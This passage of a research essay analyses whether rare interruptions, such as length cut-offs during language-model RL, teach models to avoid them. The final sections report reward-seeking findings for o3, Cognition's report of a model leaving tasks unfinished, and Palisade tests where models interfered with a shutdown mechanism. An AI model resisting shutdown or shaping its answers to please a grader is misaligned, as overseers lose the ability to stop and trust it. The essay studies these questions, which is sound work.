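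When the small memory contains an interruption, the rate in memory is one in 1,000 exposures, ten times the true rate. Suppose L is 20,000, so that the short route loses an average of 2 points a trip and the detour is better. A learner that fits its memory closely estimates the average loss at 20 points while the interruption is stored and at zero once newer data have replaced it, so it takes the detour only about a tenth of the time.

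Schaul and colleagues replay surprising transitions more often, choosing each with probability proportional to |δ|^a, where δ is the transition's latest prediction error and a is 0.6 in one version. Suppose one of 1,000 stored exposures is an interruption with an error of 100, and the others have errors of 0.1. The learner then draws the interruption about 63 times as often as any other exposure, so the interruption makes up 6% of the sample instead of 0.1%.

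This biases the estimates towards the surprising events. Schaul and colleagues correct for it with importance sampling, as REASA does in a simulator, but they can vary the strength of the correction with an exponent b, from none at b = 0 to full at b = 1. They start b at 0.4 and raise it to 1 by the end of training, arguing that bias matters most when the estimates are close to settling.

Fujimoto and colleagues work out what a learner minimises at each stage. With a squared error, prioritised replay is equivalent to ordinary replay with the error raised to the power 2 + a(1 − b), which is 2.36 at the start. Any power above 2 favours outliers. For the two-route example, their formula gives these break-even probabilities:

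| Strength of correction b | Squared error | Huber loss, κ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (full) | 1% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.19% | 16% |
| 0 (none) | 0.06% | 6% |

Prioritised replay therefore makes a learner that uses squared error avoid interruptions it should accept, but it partly offsets the Huber loss's muting effect. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the method's poor results in robot-control tasks, where learners commonly use squared error, to this bias. Schaul and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce misleadingly large errors. Their other version, which ranks transitions by error but ignores the size of the error, is less sensitive to these large errors. Neither version can replay an interruption that has left the memory.

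### Agents that return to known catastrophes

A tabular learner keeps its low estimate for an action until it tries that action again. A network's estimate can change without another try, because every update changes weights that the estimates share. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that this traps deep learners in a cycle in which the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, collects fewer and fewer new examples of it, forgets the danger, and repeats the mistake.

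Their simplest task, Adventure Seeker, puts the agent on a slope. Its position is a number between 0 and 1, and it earns that number of points at every step. Each action moves it 0.01 up or down, plus some random noise. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The agent can do well by simply climbing to some height and then stepping back. A DQN with 128 hidden units learned this quickly. With further training, it alternated between this sensible behaviour and always moving up, and it kept falling at a constant rate.

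The same pattern appeared in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An earlier version of the paper, *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), reports that a DQN typically went through 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes in this task. An on-policy learner related to Sarsa had the same trouble, so off-policy learning was not the cause.

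Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on two permanent collections of states, one from just before catastrophes and one from safer moments, and draws half its examples from each. The learner subtracts the predicted probability, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from its target:

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

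Because catastrophes are infrequent, the fear model can keep every example. On Adventure Seeker, all agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In early results on Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps after a few hundred catastrophes, but others kept failing because their fear models gave a clear warning only five steps ahead, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues settled on a fear model that predicts catastrophes up to 20 steps ahead, and their agents far outperformed the plain DQN. The method also raised scores in three Atari games, though in one of them, Seaquest, the agents lost lives about as often as before.

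Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty from an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λd when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Here λ is the fear factor, and d is an upper bound on the probability that the best behaviour enters a dangerous state. For d = 1%, the bound is 0.005 with the fear factor of 0.5 they used for Atari, and 0.4 with the factor of 40 they used for Adventure Seeker.

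The guarantee is useful only if the best behaviour stays away from danger, and it doesn't when a rare interruption is worth risking. Suppose both collections contain only the corridor before the switch. Half of the fear model's examples then label the corridor dangerous and half label it safe, so the model predicts a 50% chance of interruption, however small p is. With a fear factor above 2, the agent would take the detour at p = 0.01% as readily as at 10%.

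It is also unclear how much of the DQN's trouble comes from forgetting. Lipton and colleagues trained on the catastrophic states more often, which should have helped if the network merely lacked examples, but that didn't help. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. When its developers restarted some episodes from situations that had led to crashes, the agent's value estimates changed and it moved more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve. On Adventure Seeker, part of the problem may be that the reward rises steadily right up to the edge, so a network that extends this trend slightly too far will send the agent over.

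### What later work found about forgetting

Most later experiments study forgetting between tasks, not rare events within one task. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, a policy-gradient method without a replay memory, lost most of its skill at the first task soon after the second began. SAC, an off-policy learner with a million-step memory, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data had replaced about half of its first-task records. When the researchers mixed the four tasks throughout training, all the learners did about as well as on single tasks, so the networks had enough capacity for all four.

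They also tried penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but this reduced PPO's average drop in success rate on those tasks only from 0.90 to 0.76 at best. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, had more success with CLEAR, which replays old experience and trains the network to keep acting as it did then.

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) describes something closer to a rare event. Its agents first learned from human players and then trained by reinforcement learning. During that training they got better at the early steps of a long task but often forgot the later ones, which they seldom reached, even though those steps carried the highest rewards. The developers used CLEAR to prevent this forgetting.

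An agent that avoids interruptions ends up with fewer of them in its memory. Suppose each trip takes ten steps and the memory holds a million steps. At p = 1/10,000, an agent that takes the short route has about ten interruptions in memory. If it comes to prefer the detour and ε is 0.1, it takes the short route on only 5% of trips, and the average number of interruptions in memory falls to 0.5. Uninterrupted short trips become scarcer in the same proportion, so the network has little recent evidence of either outcome on that route.

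### When similar states share a loss

A network's estimates for similar states tend to move together. This can help when, for example, 20 entrances lead to the same switch, because an interruption after one entrance is evidence about the others. It causes errors when states look alike but carry different risks.

Suppose there are 20 equally common corridors and only one has a switch. If the network can't tell them apart, it learns one estimate for all of them, and that estimate falls by p × 100/20 points. At p = 10%, the agent loses an average of 10 points per trip through the corridor with the switch, but the shared estimate falls by only 0.5, so the agent never takes the detour. At p = 40%, the shared estimate falls by 2 points and the agent avoids all 20 corridors, even though 19 are safe. The break-even probability for the shared estimate is 20%.

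Most networks can tell such states apart to some degree, and the choice of error function affects which estimates they get right. Patterson and colleagues show that a squared error makes a network concentrate on the few states with the largest errors, which sometimes makes its estimates for all the others worse. In one small problem with two indistinguishable states, the solution under the squared error was about twenty times worse than under their Huber version. The Huber version was only slightly better in a problem with a rare loss, where the first state had a 1% chance of ending the episode with −1,000 points. Their measure averages the error over all states, so a good result doesn't mean the network valued the risky state correctly.

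Neighbouring states in an episode often look almost the same, so when a learner that bootstraps lowers its estimate for one state, its estimate for the next state may fall too. That second estimate is part of the target for the following update. Pohlen and colleagues found that this could make learning unstable when γ is close to 1. They added a penalty for changing the next state's estimate, which allowed them to train with γ = 0.999.

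A network, unlike a table, shares weights across states, so uninterrupted trips through similar places can raise its value estimate for the short route while the agent stays away from the switch. This can also lead the agent to stop avoiding the switch.

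## Can rare cut-offs teach a language model to avoid them?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores each finished answer, or the whole series of actions if the model is working as an agent. If an answer reaches a length limit or a deadline, the software cuts it off, and the answer usually gets no reward. For most language models, these cut-offs are the part of training most similar to being switched off.

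Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods. Each update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer, depending on whether the whole answer scored above or below average. Many of these methods compute the average from other answers to the same prompt, so the learner doesn't estimate values. As with whole-episode returns, a cut-off counts against every token in the answer.

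### Why random cut-offs cancel out

Suppose half of a model's answers open with one phrase and half with another, and the software cuts off 1% of answers at random. Each cut-off makes that answer's opening less likely, but cut-offs are equally likely to hit either opening, so the effects cancel on average. A random interruption that no behaviour can influence only adds noise to the updates, whatever its probability or the size of the loss.

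The noise can still have a lasting effect. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting tendencies shape its later training, simulated a learner choosing among three actions, two of which earned the same high reward. Runs with identical starting points ended with very different mixtures of the two good actions, because chance in early sampling made one more common, and the more common action then grew faster. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this spread. A few unlucky cut-offs could therefore make a model drift towards one of the two openings, even though neither is safer.

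The obvious way for a language model to reduce its risk of a cut-off is to write shorter answers. If each token carries a one-in-a-million risk of a cut-off, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of being lost, and an answer of 5,000 tokens has about a 0.5% chance. If a cut-off loses 100 points, the shorter answer scores half a point more on average.

### How long a rare habit takes to spread

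The running example carries over with small changes. An ordinary answer earns 100 points, or 0 if the software cuts it off, which happens with probability p. An avoiding answer is never cut off but earns 99, perhaps because it leaves out a detail. Let π be the share of avoiding answers. On average, an avoiding answer earns pL − c more than an ordinary one, where L = 100 and c = 1.

Geodesic derives the size of the average update for a simple policy of this kind. Each behaviour's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. With two behaviours and a learning rate η, one update therefore raises the log-odds of avoiding, ln(π/(1 − π)), by

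2ηπ(1 − π)(pL − c)

The factor π is there because the learner can reinforce only what it samples. While avoidance is rare, π itself grows by about 2ηπ²(pL − c) per update, which means that 1/π falls by a constant 2η(pL − c). Starting from a share π₀, avoidance becomes common after roughly

1 / (2ηπ₀(pL − c))

updates. If avoidance costs nothing, this is 1/(2ηπ₀pL), so the rarity of the behaviour and the rarity of the interruption multiply. The table gives the number of updates before half of all answers avoid, for L = 100, c = 0 and η = 0.01. It assumes batches large enough for the average update to be a good guide.

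| Share of answers that avoid at the start | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 66 | 660 | 6,600 |
| 1% | 540 | 5,400 | 54,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,100 | 51,000 | 510,000 |

If avoiding the interruption loses the usual 1 point, an interruption probability of 2% gives the same times as the middle column, because the net advantage of avoiding it is again 1 point. Below 1%, avoidance decreases.

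A Q-learner with accurate estimates would take the better route at once, even if it were only slightly better. But a policy-gradient learner moves towards that route slowly when the advantage is small, because the advantage determines how fast it learns as well as which route it learns to prefer.

### Scores within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

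Suppose that 15 of 16 answers earn 100 points and the other is cut off and earns 0. The average is 93.75 and the standard deviation is 24.2. An answer's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the cut-off answer scores −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. A loss of 10,000 points or a tenth of a point would give the same scores, because it scales the numerator and the denominator equally. Only the frequency of cut-offs still matters. If each answer has a small probability p of being cut off, the fraction of groups with a cut-off is about 16p, or 1.6% at p = 0.1%. In the remaining groups all the rewards are equal, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

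Even a group with a cut-off pushes the model towards avoidance only if it also contains an avoiding answer. If all 16 answers took the risk, the update only shifts probability among different ways of taking it. When avoidance and cut-offs each occur in 0.1% of answers, a group of 16 contains both about once in 4,200 groups. The avoiding answer then scores only +0.26, whereas a lone success among 15 failures would score +3.87. This is one reason a model can learn to repeat a rare success, like those Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied, much faster than it learns to avoid a rare failure.

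Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the one-point penalty for avoiding interruptions. If one answer in a group of 16 avoids and none of the others is cut off, the avoiding answer earns 99 while the rest earn 100, and it scores −3.87. If one of the other 15 is cut off, the avoiding answer scores only +0.22. Its average score is positive only when p is above about 15%, even though avoiding is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. If nearly all answers avoid, a lone ordinary answer scores +3.87 when it finishes and −3.87 when it is cut off, so risk-taking spreads again unless p is above 50%. At p = 2%, a model trained this way would lose the habit of avoiding interruptions, even though avoiding them saves two points on average and gives up only one.

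Liu and colleagues (2025) drop the division by the standard deviation from group scoring, as *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) notes. The cut-off answer then scores −93.75 and each of the others +6.25. When one answer avoids the risk and the other 15 take it, the avoiding answer's average score is 15/16 × (pL − c), so the break-even probability is again 1%. But a single loss of 10,000 points would dominate its batch.

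The 15% figure is an extreme case because it assumes that the answers are otherwise equally good. If the model gets a task right only half the time, nearly every group has a standard deviation close to 50, with or without a cut-off. Dividing by a nearly constant number doesn't distort the comparison much, and the break-even probability is about 2%. It is 2% rather than 1% because half of all cut-offs affect answers that would have earned nothing anyway. In this case, though, a cut-off answer scores about −1, the same as an ordinary wrong answer, and there are far more wrong answers than cut-off ones.

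*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system built on GRPO, adds a filter that makes rare interruptions more prominent in training than they were in the model's experience. Groups with identical rewards contribute nothing to the update, so the software discards them and samples other prompts instead, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. On tasks that the model always solves unless interrupted, a group passes the filter only if at least one attempt was cut off. At p = 0.1%, such groups make up 1.6% of those sampled from these tasks but all of those that reach the update. The filter acts like prioritised replay without a correction for the extra sampling.

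### Punish the cut-off answer, or leave it out?

Length limits are the closest thing to a real test of whether models learn from interruptions. Developers have tried several ways of recording a cut-off answer, and some have compared the results.

*DAPO* reports that the system penalizes cut-off answers by default, so sound reasoning may lose points only because it was long. One alternative is to mask the cut-off answer, so that the update skips all its tokens. A masked cut-off is close to a deleted trip. The other answers in its group may still score +0.26 each, but answers that take steps to avoid a cut-off are hardly more common among them than usual, so masking removes nearly all the pressure to avoid.

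The other alternative, called soft overlong punishment, takes away points before the limit is reached. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the deduction as

λ × max(0, (length − safe length) / (limit − safe length))

With a safe length of 8,000 tokens and a limit of 10,000, an answer of 9,000 tokens loses half of λ. The model can therefore learn from near misses even when cut-offs are rare. If one answer in a thousand reaches the limit but one in twenty passes the safe length, the model is penalised fifty times as often as it would be for cut-offs alone. When someone presses an off switch at random, there are no near misses to penalise.

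*VL Norm* (2025) compares these options on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Masking produced the longest answers of the methods tested, probably because overlong answers were no longer penalized, and soft punishment produced the shortest. Neither improved accuracy. The effects on length are in the direction we would expect if models learn only from the cut-offs included in the update.

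*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a more detailed comparison, using a model trained on mathematics in stages with increasing length limits. In the first stage, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, masking made training more stable and improved results. In the fourth, at about 32,000 tokens, penalising cut-off answers worked better, especially on coding tests, and the model also wrote more concisely. The report mentions that the Skywork-OR1 project found no clear benefit from masking, but tested only the 8,000-token stage.

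The reversal may have occurred because a tight limit cuts off many good answers, which makes the penalty a poor guide to quality, whereas an answer still going after 32,000 tokens has more often gone wrong. If so, the penalty became more useful as cut-offs became rarer. That would give some support to the idea that uncommon cut-offs can teach a model something, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their frequency, because the model had also changed by the fourth stage.

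The rest of the reward also affects how often a model is cut off. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained agents that search for answers to questions. When the reward gave partial credit for overlapping words, the share of outputs that hit the length limit fell during the longest run, but it stayed high when only an exact match counted. With partial credit, the number of searches and the length of the outputs also fell, so the agents may have been learning to search more efficiently and reached the limit less often as a by-product.

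The conditions in all these experiments make learning easier. A model's answers already vary in length, so answers short enough to avoid the cut-off are common from the start (π₀ in the growth formula is large). Whether an answer hits the limit also depends almost entirely on what the model writes. None of the experiments tests a one-in-a-thousand interruption that only an unusual act could prevent.

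### Two kinds of cut-off in one training run

A single training run can treat similar interruptions differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained Beam, a large model for coding and agentic work, on more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. Each attempt had a token budget based on the effort level specified in the prompt. If the model used up the budget, the software ended the attempt and gave it no reward for correctness. Each attempt also had a deadline, and the software discarded attempts that overran it.

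Beam could therefore learn to avoid running out of tokens, but running out of time gave it nothing to learn from. Half its attempts finished within about 12 minutes, while roughly 2% took more than an hour. If an agent waited for slow programs and missed its deadline, the attempt would not receive a low score. It would only make the group smaller, and the software dropped the whole group if too few attempts finished in time. Token use and time are related, so a model that learns to use fewer tokens will also miss fewer deadlines.

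Developers can stop an entire training run, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its most capable models, without the stop appearing in the training data. They save the model's weights and continue from them later. No answer scores lower because of the pause, so there is no penalty to associate with what the model did beforehand. The nearest thing to a trace in Beam's run is that the model that generated the answers and the model being trained matched more closely than usual just after a restart. The mismatch was 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the report's scale, against a typical 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Such a difference changes how fresh the data are but doesn't reward or punish anything.

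Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) was nearly full, even when plenty of room remained. This behavior resembles a learned response to cut-offs, but it could equally come from training the model to track its remaining space, or from human text about deadlines. Cognition observed only the finished model, so its report can't establish which explanation is correct.

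### Which traits spread in training

Researchers have recently borrowed from evolutionary biology to predict which habits grow during reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, for language models. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that output's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is then

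Cov(ω, s)

the covariance between the two. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this equals π(1 − π) times the difference in average ω between answers with the trait and answers without it. If no answer shows the trait, the change is zero, however useful the trait would be.

The equation requires only that the trait go together with reward, not that it cause the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the models learned within 100 updates of 128 answers each to follow almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Following the suggestion was useful on a large share of questions and easy to discover by chance, so both factors that slow the learning of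 rare avoidance were missing.

Reflection used a related equation to forecast Beam's habits. It has the same form as the growth formula above, except that the advantage g is in units of the standard deviation within a group:

change in log-odds per unit of training ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here κη is a single learning constant that the developers fitted on one run and reused on others. They measured g and π from a few dozen groups of answers before training. The equation correctly predicted whether unwanted habits would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A matching equation for the reward predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the model's best result in several tries before training. Habits with g near zero stay at about their original level.

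A rare cut-off gives avoidance a g very near zero. If the model solves each task half the time, the standard deviation is 50 points. If avoidance also has no downside, then at p = 0.1% it gains an average of 0.05 points, which makes g about 0.001. Whether an answer happens to be right or wrong moves its score by about 1 on the same scale, so the learner needs about a million avoiding answers before the accumulated advantage is as large as the accumulated noise. If 0.1% of answers avoid the cut-off, that takes a billion answers, ten times as many as Beam produced in its whole run. A forecast based on a few dozen groups couldn't distinguish such a trait from one with no advantage.

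The model can learn much more about cut-offs from tasks it always solves, because only cut-offs make the rewards for those tasks differ. If 100 million answers to such tasks were divided into groups of 16, about 1,500 groups would include both an answer that avoids cut-offs and one that is cut off. But developers tend to remove easy tasks. Reflection kept only tasks that Beam sometimes failed, because a model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

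### Weak advantages and shared habits

In Geodesic's model, a slightly better behaviour can stay rare for a long time and then take over. In one example, an honest method succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always succeeds. If the cheat is rare enough at the start, the learner first becomes honest, because honesty is far better than failing and much more common than cheating. With enough further training, it switches to the cheat. When Geodesic simulated small random batches instead of exact averages, some runs found the cheat early even from starting points that looked safe. Avoidance with a small net benefit should likewise stay rare for a long time before it takes over, and how long should vary from run to run.

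That assumes the benefit lasts. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training produces "reward-seeking", the habit of reasoning explicitly about how to get reward. The habit starts out rare but helpful. The model being trained also improves at each task in task-specific ways, and if it improves fast enough, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it spreads.

A rare avoiding habit could also fail to spread if cut-offs disappear too quickly. Suppose avoidance sacrifices no reward and starts in 0.1% of answers, while p starts at 1% and halves every 10,000 updates because the model's ordinary answers get shorter as it becomes more skilled. With the settings used for the table, avoidance needed about 51,000 updates when p was constant. With p falling, it levels off at about 0.14% of answers, however long training continues, because the cut-offs have almost disappeared.

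In *Physics of RL*, varied training favours general habits because a habit that works in many environments is reinforced in all of them, while a task-specific skill has to develop separately in each. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it prevails, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

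For interruptions, this means a model is more likely to learn a general habit, such as finishing early, than a trick that disables one particular timer. If a thousand environments each cut off 0.1% of attempts, together they can provide enough evidence to teach the habit, even though no single one does. But spreading a fixed number of attempts across more environments doesn't increase the total number of cut-offs. It favors the general habit only because each task-specific trick gets a thousandth of the training it would get in a single environment.

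It is still uncertain how well these theories describe real models. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in size and in how much reinforcement learning they went through, so the results don't contradict each other. But if reinforcement learning doesn't reliably strengthen a habit that increases reward in almost every environment, it is much less likely to strengthen one that does so once in a thousand attempts.

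### What shutdown tests can't show

In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, several trained language models, most often OpenAI's o3, interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish their tasks. They could have done this without learning from rare interruptions in training. A language model can read the shutdown notice and work out that stopping would leave the task incomplete, which a learner without a model of the switch can't do. Training on hard problems also rewards getting past all kinds of obstacles, and a language model may treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. The tests didn't measure how often training cut the models off or whether those cut-offs reached an update. To find out whether rare interruptions contribute to the resistance, developers would have to train copies of the same model with different rates of interruption and give them all the same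 test.
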